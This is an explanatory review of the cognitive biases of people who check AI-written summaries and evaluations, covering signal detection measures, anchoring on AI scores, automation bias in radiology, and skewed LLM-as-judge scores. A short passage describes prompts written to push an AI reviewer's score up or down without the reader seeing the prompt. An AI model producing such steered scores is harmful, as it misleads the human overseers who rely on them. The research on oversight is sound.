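# Cognitive biases of people who review AI-written summaries and evaluation reports

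## What reviewers of AI-written reports do and how their errors are measured

People increasingly check an AI system's work by reading AI-written reports on it, such as a summary of a long record, a score with a paragraph of reasons, or the text beside a dashboard chart. A reviewer is the person who must accept, correct or reject such a report. Psychologists have long studied how human judgement errs in predictable directions and how people behave when a machine advises them. Researchers draw on both lines of work to study which errors in AI-written reports reviewers catch and which they let pass.

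*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego Health who tried a tool that summarises a patient's notes inside the health record. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as moderate, but the cardiologist had written "severe". A severe stenosis may need a new valve, while doctors usually just monitor a moderate one. The physician caught the error by comparing the summary with the cardiology note. This was a test of an early version of GPT-4 and did not affect treatment. In ordinary use, a doctor who approved that summary would have passed the error on to the next reader with their approval attached.

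Besides clinicians, reviewers include teachers, who read software reports on whether a student's essay came from an AI, and data checkers, who confirm or reject details that an AI system has extracted from documents. Participants in the two online experiments of *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* took the role of data checkers. Developers read an AI's account of the code it has changed, and safety staff read AI-written summaries of tests on other AI systems.

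Official rules tend to specify who is responsible but leave the task itself vague. *Regulating the drafting fiction* analyses guidance on AI scribes, tools that turn a medical consultation into a written note. The documents all require the clinician to verify the note before signing it, but they differ on what verifying means. One requires the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", although nobody can confirm completeness by reading the note alone.

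How much a reviewer can verify depends on access to the source material, meaning the records, transcripts, data or documents that the report describes. The San Diego physicians had it in the same software as the summary. A developer can read the whole code change instead of the AI's description, and an analyst can open the company filings behind a table of figures, but this takes up the time that the report was supposed to save. Some reviewers cannot see the source at all. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* gives the example of a teacher who receives the line "AI content: 87%" about an essay. The teacher did not watch the student write and usually has no recording to consult. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, epistemic access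 (a way of knowing what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. The teacher lacks epistemic access, and being careful does not replace it.

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared conditions close to these three situations. They showed 560 people in the United States nine questions each, with answers written by language models. A third of the answers were correct, a third contained a minor falsehood and a third a major one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results beside each answer, and the last had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of what they found. Everyone rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. Both groups with search results rated the false answers lower than the group without them did. Only the people who searched for themselves also rated the correct answers higher, and they were more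 confident in their ratings overall. But they were required to search, so the study does not measure how many people would choose to.

### Faults in the text and faults of the reviewer

A false statement in a report either conflicts with the source or has no support in it; researchers call the unsupported kind a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists examples of both. One summary reported a negative examination result as positive, and in eleven instances the AI added details of follow-up care that were not in the original note. A false reason is harder to spot than a false result. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medicine to worsening control of the disease. A clinician who went back to the full record found that the doctor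 had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The clinicians in that study found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those that other clinicians had written.

An omission leaves out something that the reader needed. One San Diego summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the notes it covered. Physicians in that test reported omissions far more often than false statements. Changed framing is subtler because every fact may still be correct. If a patient discusses a drug's side effects with her doctor and decides against it, a summary that describes her as "refusing medication" reports the same decision, but the next doctor may treat her as uncooperative. Some researchers use more detailed categories. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document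 for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents, has seven, including contradictions and language errors.

A reviewer can fail in two ways. A miss is an error in the report that the reviewer accepts as correct, and a false alarm is a correct statement that the reviewer marks as wrong. False alarms take up time, and a reviewer who acts on one may replace a true statement with a false one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies.

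The phrase "errors of omission" has two meanings in this field. Kahl and colleagues use it to mean things missing from a summary. In research on automation, it means a person's failure to act on a problem because the machine did not point it out. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) uses it in this second sense. Here, "omission" always means a fault in the text.

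### Bias and reasonable reliance

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement that pushes many people, or one person on many occasions, in the same direction. Random error has no direction, so a tired reader may overlook a wrong dose on Monday and a wrong date on Tuesday. A second reader will probably overlook other things, so two readers catch more than one. The second reader adds much less if both miss the same wrong figures because the summary opens with a reassuring verdict. To find a bias, experimenters randomly assign readers to versions of a report that differ in a feature unrelated to its truth, then compare the groups' average judgements.

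Some features, however, do bear on whether a report is true. A reader who accepts more of a report because an AI wrote it is making a mistake only if the AI deserves less trust than that. Some tools deserve considerable trust. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries in a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness between the AI's versions and the physicians'. Radiologists were also right to rely on AI in a Swedish trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. With AI support they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with standard reading, while their reading workload fell by 44%. People can also rely on AI too little. In another trial that Sánchez covers, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and physicians without it 74%, while the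 model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access apparently did not get, or did not accept, much of the useful advice the model could have given them.

So when is it reasonable to skip a check? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model. Suppose a draft contains at most one error that matters, with probability q. A reviewer who keeps looking finds it after κ minutes on average, repair takes R minutes, and an error that slips through costs L minutes of somebody's time later. The first minute of checking finds the error with a probability of roughly q/κ and then saves L − R minutes. That is worth a minute only if q exceeds a threshold:

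q† = κ / (L − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, the threshold q† is 0.85%. If the AI makes errors in a smaller share of drafts, a sensible reviewer does not check at all and will occasionally pass an error without having done anything wrong. Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†), which is about nine minutes for a draft with a 5% chance of error.

In this model, bias is a false belief about q, how often the AI errs. If the AI errs often enough for everyone to do some checking, overrating it wastes more time than underrating it. A reviewer who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of reviewing per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A reviewer who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only 7 minutes overall. Lijo, an independent researcher, has tested the model only on AI reviewers, and the exact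 figures depend on its assumption about how quickly a search succeeds. Even without that assumption, people who overrate a tool check it no more than people who judge it accurately, and let through at least as many errors.

Real data seldom show whether people skip checks because they trust a tool too much or because they sensibly save effort. Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for medical documents at least weekly. These users said that they checked 70% of the drafts line by line on average, and 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. They may have been complacent, or they may have skipped the routine letters and read the discharge summaries carefully. The survey did not record which drafts they skipped. Lijo raises the same problem about an experiment in which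 management consultants used an AI on a task it handled badly. They worked faster than colleagues without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have overrated the AI, or they may have correctly judged that little depended on the task because it was only an exercise.

Many experimenters settle for defining appropriate reliance by outcome. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* cites one such definition, in which appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and one's own judgement when it is not. This works well as a score in an experiment, but it is a harsh standard for a person, because the reviewer learns which advice was wrong only afterwards, if ever. Reviewers ordinarily work under the same condition as the judges in *Confirmation bias* (2025), who knew that their AI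 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists commonly use signal detection theory to analyze decisions of this kind, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. Each statement in a report arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer objects when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong statements arouse more suspicion on average, but the levels overlap because some true statements look odd and some false ones look ordinary.

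An experimenter who knows which statements are wrong can measure two rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong statements to which the reviewer objects, so the share of misses is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate F is the share of correct statements to which the reviewer objects. The theory converts both rates with the function z, where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The conversion matters because equal steps in percentage are not equal steps in ability. Going from 50% to 60% takes a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, while going from 89% to 99% takes more than one standard deviation.

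Now let suspicion about correct statements follow a bell curve centred on 0, and suspicion about wrong statements a bell curve of the same width centred on d'. The reviewer objects above some threshold t. The share of correct statements above t is F, which makes z(F) equal to −t. The share of wrong statements above t is H, which makes z(H) equal to d' − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

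d' = z(H) − z(F)

This is sensitivity, the distance between the two curves, or how well the reviewer tells wrong statements from right ones whatever his or her readiness to object. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the halfway point between the curves, t − d'/2, which works out as:

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

At c = 0, the reviewer leans neither way. At higher values, the reviewer needs more suspicion before objecting, and so objects less.

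In a hypothetical report of 1,000 statements, 50 are wrong. (Real reports may contain fewer false statements. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues that found a 1.47% hallucination rate across 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes.) Reviewer A has H = 0.80 and F = 0.10. The z values are 0.84 and −1.28, which gives d' = 2.12 and c = 0.22. Reviewer B has H = 0.53 and F = 0.02, with z values of 0.08 and −2.05, which gives d' = 2.13 and c = 0.99. The two are about equally good at telling wrong statements from right ones, but B needs stronger evidence before marking a statement wrong. As a result, B misses about 23 errors and raises 19 false alarms, while A misses 10 errors and raises 95 false alarms.

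B is more cautious about flagging errors, and so raises 76 fewer false alarms than A but misses about 13 more errors. A is therefore the better reviewer if a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm, which is often the case in medical records.

People with a high criterion for reporting what they see can easily appear not to have seen it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) flashed an unexpected red line on a screen while people judged which arm of a cross was longer. About 29% then said that they had noticed nothing unusual, but 64% of these people correctly guessed which side the line had been on, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A later experiment also asked some people who had been shown no extra object whether they had noticed anything unusual. The false-alarm rate was 7% and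 the hit rate was 71%, which gives a criterion of 0.45. As a group, people had seen more than they were ready to report. Similarly, some physicians in San Diego rated a summary positively and then described its faults in the comment box, so their ratings alone would have suggested that they saw nothing wrong.

### Why accuracy alone is not enough

Accuracy is the share of all statements that a reviewer judges correctly. On the 1,000-statement report, A judges 895 correctly and B about 958. B is clearly better by this measure, even though B misses more than twice as many of the report's errors as A does. Someone who approved the report without reading it would get 950 right and also beat A. The ranking depends on the share of statements that are wrong. On a test in which half are wrong, A would score 85% and B about 76%, even if both reviewed in the same way as before.

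A study that reports only one number can make different reviewers look the same. For example, a third reviewer, C, catches the same share of errors as B, and a fourth, D, has the same accuracy as A.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 95 | 89.5% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | about 27 | 19 | 95.8% | 2.13 | 0.99 |
| C | about 27 | 285 | 69.2% | 0.60 | 0.22 |
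| D | 10 | 65 | 89.5% | 0.65 | 1.16 |

Suppose a change to a report, such as a confident opening line, cuts the share of errors that reviewers catch from 80% to 53%. Reviewers who now behave like B can still tell wrong from right but have become reluctant to say so, while those who behave like C have lost most of that ability and object almost at random. Telling people to flag anything doubtful could remedy the reluctance, but it would do little for C except add to the 285 false alarms. Accuracy does not show what changed either, because many pairs of H and F produce the same accuracy. A study could find no change in accuracy even though its reviewers had gone from behaving like A to behaving like D, who catch a quarter as many errors.

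Accuracy is also a poor target when errors are rare. To get the highest possible accuracy on this report, a reviewer with A's sensitivity would have to raise the criterion to about 1.4, and would then miss about 31 of the 50 errors. Accuracy is a poor target for people who take advice from a usually correct machine, too. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. A participant who always agreed with the program would have scored 80%. Some earlier studies that Tatasciore and colleagues review found that people who saw more of such a program's reasoning agreed with it more often, and were no better, or even worse, at rejecting wrong advice.

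Both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are therefore needed, but many studies report only one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Litvak did not count false positives, so the best system may have been good at recognizing errors, or it may have flagged nearly everything. A smaller problem is that z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. Nartker and colleagues use a common correction, which adds half a case to each count. This correction can mislead when errors are rare. It gives the person who approved all 1,000 statements unread a d' of about 0.9, even though that person showed no ability to tell errors from correct statements.

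*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) points out that average ratings have the same weakness as accuracy. If people rate false statements lower under some condition, they may have become more discerning or just more suspicious of all statements. Their ratings of true statements can help show which. In the experiment of Nahar and colleagues, people who ran their own searches lowered their ratings of false answers and raised their ratings of correct ones. A general change in suspicion would have moved both ratings in the same direction, so these people had probably become better at telling correct answers from false ones.

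Omissions are hard to measure this way, because a reviewer who marks statements in a report has nothing to mark where a fact is missing. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. An experimenter can still count hits by listing in advance what the summary should contain. A false alarm rate is harder to calculate, because it requires dividing by the number of things that a good summary rightly leaves out, and there is no natural way to count them.

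## Anchoring on a score or verdict the report supplies

Many AI-written reports open with a score or a verdict, such as "7 out of 10" or "low risk", before giving the reasons. A score is harder to review than a statement of fact because it can be wrong by a little or a lot. If work deserves a 5 and the report gives it an 8, a reviewer may see that 8 is too high and still settle on 7.

Anchoring is the tendency to let the first value you see influence a later judgement more than it should as evidence. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 using a number that was irrelevant to the question. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among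 people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Researchers often express the strength of the pull as an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate with the high anchor − median estimate with the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

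The index depends on which anchors the experimenter picks, since an absurdly high one inflates the denominator and can make a strong effect look weak. To avoid this, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first asked a separate group for estimates without any anchor, then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. The unanchored answers also let them convert anchored estimates into percentiles and pool questions about different quantities. They found that people lean towards the anchor even when they only have to say whether the true value is above or below it, so a score already influences a reviewer who is asked whether it is too high.

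### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor, adjust, and stop too soon. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest from there, so each group supplied its own anchor. On this account, a reviewer starts at the report's score of, say, 8, takes something off for each fault, and stops as soon as the score seems plausible.

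A later explanation, selective accessibility, attributes the bias to what people recall. To decide whether an essay deserves an 8, a reviewer looks for reasons to give it one, such as a clear argument or a good example. Those strengths then come to mind first when the reviewer chooses a score, so the 8 may bias the score even if the reviewer never adjusts from it.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. Extra time and effort should help a reviewer who stops adjusting too early, but not one who spends the extra time finding more strengths. That reviewer needs a reason to look for faults. Selective recall could also affect people who reject the score outright. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, argues that noticing a wrong suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's whole view of a problem has shifted. A scientist can reject every comment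 an AI makes on a grant proposal and still worry afterward about the problems the AI raised.

How far an anchor moves people also depends on how unsure they are. Lee and Morewedge (2021) separate this uncertainty from bias by asking people which values they find plausible. Suppose a reviewer thinks a piece of work could deserve anything from 3 to 7, sees a score of 8 and settles on 6. That is 1 point from the end of the range nearest the anchor, and the range is 4 points wide, so the skew is 0.25. An unbiased reviewer would choose the middle of the range, with a skew of 0.5. A better-informed reviewer with the same skew of 0.25, who finds only 4.5 to 5.5 plausible, would choose 5.25. Both reviewers correct for the anchor equally badly, but the first ends up 1 point above the middle of the range and the second only a quarter of a point. A large anchoring index can therefore mean simply that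 people had little idea of the answer, as reviewers who cannot see the source material usually do.

### How much weight a score deserves

Unlike the number on the wheel, a report's score normally deserves some weight. Suppose that the reviewer's own reading is 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and the report says 8, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard way to combine two unbiased, independent estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. The reviewer's reading has a precision of 1 and the report's score a precision of 0.25, so the report's weight is

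w = 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2

and the verdict should be 5 + 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 5.6. A reviewer who ends at 7 has moved two of the three points towards the report and so has given it a weight of 0.67. That would be right only if the report's standard deviation were about 0.7, making it more precise than the reviewer's own reading.

This weight is the anchoring index. If an experimenter randomly shows some reviewers an 8 and others a 2 for the same work, and all of them give the report a weight of 0.67, the two groups' verdicts will differ by 0.67 × 6 points and the index will be 0.67. The right weight for the wheel is zero, so the whole 0.36 is bias, whereas the right weight for this report is 0.2, so only the other 0.47 is anchoring. A high index therefore doesn't prove bias in a study where people had good reason to believe the score.

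The right weight for a report can be much higher than 0.2. For example, a reviewer whose own reading had a standard deviation of 4 should give this report a weight of 0.8. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, cite research in which seeing an earlier score could improve human raters' noisy ratings.

The report's proper weight can also be lower, because the calculation assumes that the report's errors and the reviewer's are unrelated, and the same confident abstract may have made both assessments too favorable. With the standard deviations of 1 and 2 above, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces that weight to zero.

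The order of reading also matters, because the calculation is correct only if the reviewer reached the 5 independently. If the reviewer saw the 8 first and it had already raised their "own reading" to 5.6, applying the weight of 0.2 again would give 6.1 and count the report twice. Some procedures therefore have reviewers record a judgement before they open the report.

Even an accurate number can act as an anchor when the reviewer needs to estimate a different quantity. Tversky and Kahneman discuss an experiment in which most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red rather than once from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. They explained that people start from the 90% and do not adjust down far enough. A reader who learns that over 98% of an AI's sentences contain no hallucination may similarly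 assume that a whole note is almost certainly clean. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in clinical notes. At that rate, a 50-sentence note would be free of hallucinations only 48% of the time, if they occurred independently.

### Experts who did not notice the anchor

Professional experience does not reliably protect people from anchoring. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment in which judges read about a criminal case and considered a prosecutor's demand for a sentence of either 34 or 12 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer for the same crime, an anchoring index of roughly 0.36, which is about the same as for the wheel. The judges knew that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor, so they had no reason to treat it as information about the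 case, as they might a real prosecutor's demand. In another experiment, which Requarth recounts, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll affected the sentence they chose.

Requarth also describes a 1987 study in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the listing price influenced their valuations as strongly as it influenced those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. A later comparison of agents and students, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% for the agents.

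Some of that 67% may have been reasonable, because a seller who knows the house usually sets the price with its value in mind. The denials are more troubling, because a reviewer who sincerely believes that the score played no part won't ask whether it deserved any weight. An organisation therefore can't rely on asking reviewers whether a report's scores sway them, and has to vary the scores and compare the verdicts.

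People seem no better at noticing when an AI's text influences them. In a study from March 2026 that Requarth describes, participants wrote essays on contested subjects such as the death penalty while a program offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes moved toward the position in the suggestions, although most participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning them beforehand did not prevent the shift, and debriefing them afterwards did not undo it. The suggestions contained arguments as well as a position, so this was persuasion as much as anchoring.

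### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on how professionals respond to a supposed AI's verdicts is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which guides what happens to the patient next. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The Radiological Society of North America's press release on the study, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the number of suggestions in each group.

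| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, still chose the wrong category more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group.

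The table also indicates that the very experienced readers were better at telling when a suggestion was wrong, not just more willing to reject one. A hit here means giving the correct category despite a wrong suggestion, and a false alarm means departing from a correct suggestion. The inexperienced readers had a hit rate of 19.8% and a false-alarm rate of 20.3%, so they overruled correct suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones. The very experienced readers had rates of 45.5% and 17.7%. On these averages, d' is about 0 for the inexperienced group and 0.8 for the very experienced one. Both d' values are minimums, because a reader who rejects a wrong suggestion may then choose another wrong category. If the rates in the table hold for the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group rated about 62% of them correctly, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

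The radiologists scored the 79.7% in the first column with the help of correct suggestions, so it doesn't show how well they would have done alone, and the gap between the two columns doesn't show only the damage done by bad advice. The same row could come from a group that would have scored 60% alone, gained about 20 points from right suggestions and lost about 40 from wrong ones. It could also come from a group that would have scored 40% alone, gained about 40 points and lost about 20.

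The radiologists also had reason to trust the AI. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, a reader with no prior opinion of the system could reasonably put the chance that the next one was right at about 92%, but only 70% of the later suggestions were right. How much this opening run contributed is uncertain, and Beck and colleagues found that an AI's early accuracy made no difference in their experiment. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but it does not measure how often this happens in a clinic.

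The experiment also cannot separate anchoring from deference to a machine. A radiologist might have chosen the suggested category because they saw it first or because an AI had apparently chosen it. The suggestions were simulated, and the researchers told no group that they came from a human colleague. Sánchez cites another experiment that did vary the label. The same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. This suggests that physicians don't defer especially to machines, but they may have either trusted the adviser or anchored on the first answer they saw. To find out which, an experimenter would need another group who see the same answer and know that it is random, as with the wheel.

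Studies that also test the same people without AI give a proper baseline. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers alone and 39% with the tool. Practice could have affected the second reading, but it should have helped readers find more cancers.

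In the 14 healthy cases where the tool had wrongly marked something, readers correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the tool. If they had treated every mark as a verdict of "suspicious", they should have cleared fewer with the tool. The scores beside the marks may explain this. On one normal mammogram, the tool marked three places and scored two of them at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that image when working alone, but only two did so with the tool. The low scores may have reassured them. This is a guess from one image, but it suggests that a score can influence readers differently from the warning it accompanies.

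False alarms did mislead some readers of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, in 20 scans with and without AI. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers' share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers' share stayed at 63.3%. In Dratsch's study, experience protected readers only in part. The difference may be chance, since both studies had so few very experienced readers, or it may be easier for a specialist to dismiss a mark on a visible blood vessel than to choose between neighbouring categories on a scale.

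Researchers can also miss anchoring because of how they score answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) is a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw a numerical risk and a sentence interpreting it, which is closer to an AI-written report than what readers saw in the other imaging studies. The study counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This includes trainees who adopt the suggestion and any who would have made the same mistake alone. But if the truth is "benign", the AI suggests "malignant" and the trainee chooses the category in between, the answer isn't counted, even though anchoring typically produces this kind of compromise.

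### Scores that are skewed before anyone reads them

So far, an experimenter has chosen the number used as the anchor. In practice an AI produces it, and it may be too high or too low in a predictable way. One possible reason is that the AI's own input contained an anchor. Developers often use language models as judges to score other text and decide whether it passes, and the material given to a later judge may still include an earlier judge's score.

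Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect of such leftovers. They had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition the models saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another they were also told that the text was a revision. In the last they were also given the attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Across some 185,000 valid answers, seven of the eight models scored the same texts lower on average in the last condition than in the first. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, the exception. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

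Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, but the effect differs from the wheel's. When they looked more closely at selected models and tasks, they found that adding the block of information changed the scores markedly, while changing the number inside it made comparatively little difference. An index calculated from two of their prior scores, say 1 and 3, would therefore be small. The judges may have been reacting to being told that somebody had already failed the text. Every prior score was a failing one, so the experiment cannot show whether a high score would have raised the judges' scores. Like the radiologists, the judges had no way of knowing that the information was worthless.

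A further test used categories instead of scores, which is closer to the usual meaning of anchoring. On human-labelled industry data, showing the judge a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of its error corrections and changed 10% of its correct judgements to the wrong label. On the scoring task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the earlier information reduced the overall effect.

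Agreement between AI evaluations can therefore be very weak evidence for a human reviewer. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, with a reading of 5, sees three AI evaluations that all give a score of 8, each with a standard deviation of 2. If the three are independent, their combined weight is 0.43 and the reviewer should move to 6.3. If the second and third repeat the first, the reviewer should still move only to 5.6. A dashboard with three matching scores looks the same in both cases unless it also shows what each evaluator saw.

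AI evaluations can also be skewed when there is no earlier score to copy. Scientific peer review is a good place to test this, because human scores exist for the same papers. Researchers also already receive AI reviews of their work. In 2026, the AAAI conference gave every main-track submission one clearly labelled AI review. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three language models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in the same versions that the human reviewers had seen. The human reviewers' average score was 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and the Llama and Qwen models each averaged 7.9.

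Human reviewers can be too harsh, so a higher average alone does not prove that the models were wrong. A better test is whether the models' scores distinguish good papers from bad ones. Human scores were 1.53 points higher for accepted papers than for rejected ones, as expected, since the conference bases its decisions largely on human reviews. GPT-5's scores were 0.87 points higher for accepted papers and correlated reasonably well with the human scores (r = 0.62). Llama gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected papers an average of 8.03.

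These faults call for different treatment, though an 8 from GPT-5 looks the same on the page as an 8 from Llama. A reviewer who knows that GPT-5 scores about 2.5 points too high can subtract that amount first. Its 8 then becomes 5.5, and a reviewer who would have given the paper a 5 should move only to 5.1. Subtraction can't correct Llama's scores, because they hardly vary with the quality of the paper, so the reviewer should give them a weight of about zero.

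GPT-5's written comments were less favorable than its scores. Its reviews contained a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11 in the human reviews, and they covered more of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised than another human reviewer typically did. A reader who looks only at the score therefore gets a more favorable view of the paper than one who also reads the criticisms.

*Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Its dataset contains about 81,000 AI-written reviews of ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025, all from a service built on GPT-4o. The AI's ratings agreed with the conference's decisions only for accepted papers. A reviewer who recommends accepting nearly every paper would produce the same pattern. Demetrio and colleagues also wrote separate prompts to induce a favourable or an unfavourable score for the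 same paper. Someone who commissions a report can do the same, and the person reviewing it normally sees the score without the prompt.

The harm a generous score does depends on how much weight the reviewer gives it. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, the average rejected paper received 3.65 from human reviewers and 6.41 from GPT-5. A reviewer who started from the human score and gave GPT-5's score a weight of 0.2 would end at 4.2. With a weight of 0.67, the reviewer would end at 5.5, which is higher than the 5.18 that human reviewers gave the average accepted paper. That weight would also raise the average accepted paper to about 6.6, so a conference that takes only the top-ranked papers would be partly protected. But if the conference used a fixed pass mark of 5, the average rejected paper would pass.

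## Whether people check an AI's report less than a person's

Reviewers may give a score more or less weight depending on who they think produced it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence because a machine produced it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount an output for the same reason. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015, when they found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms did better than humans overall.

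Unlike automation bias, anchoring does not depend on who the reviewer believes wrote the report. Suppose a reviewer would give an essay a 5 on their own, but reads a report that gives it an 8. If they settle on 7 whether they believe an AI or a colleague wrote the report, the change comes from the number itself or from a general willingness to take advice. If they settle on 7 when they believe an AI wrote it and 6 when they believe a colleague did, the extra point comes from their belief about the author. That point is automation bias only if the AI deserves no more trust than the colleague.

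Many researchers use the terms "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" without comparing how people treat advice from an AI and advice from a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of the American public and of cadets at the West Point military academy, counts following incorrect advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. These figures don't show that people responded this way because the advice came from an AI, because someone who ignores everybody's advice would also count as averse to algorithms.

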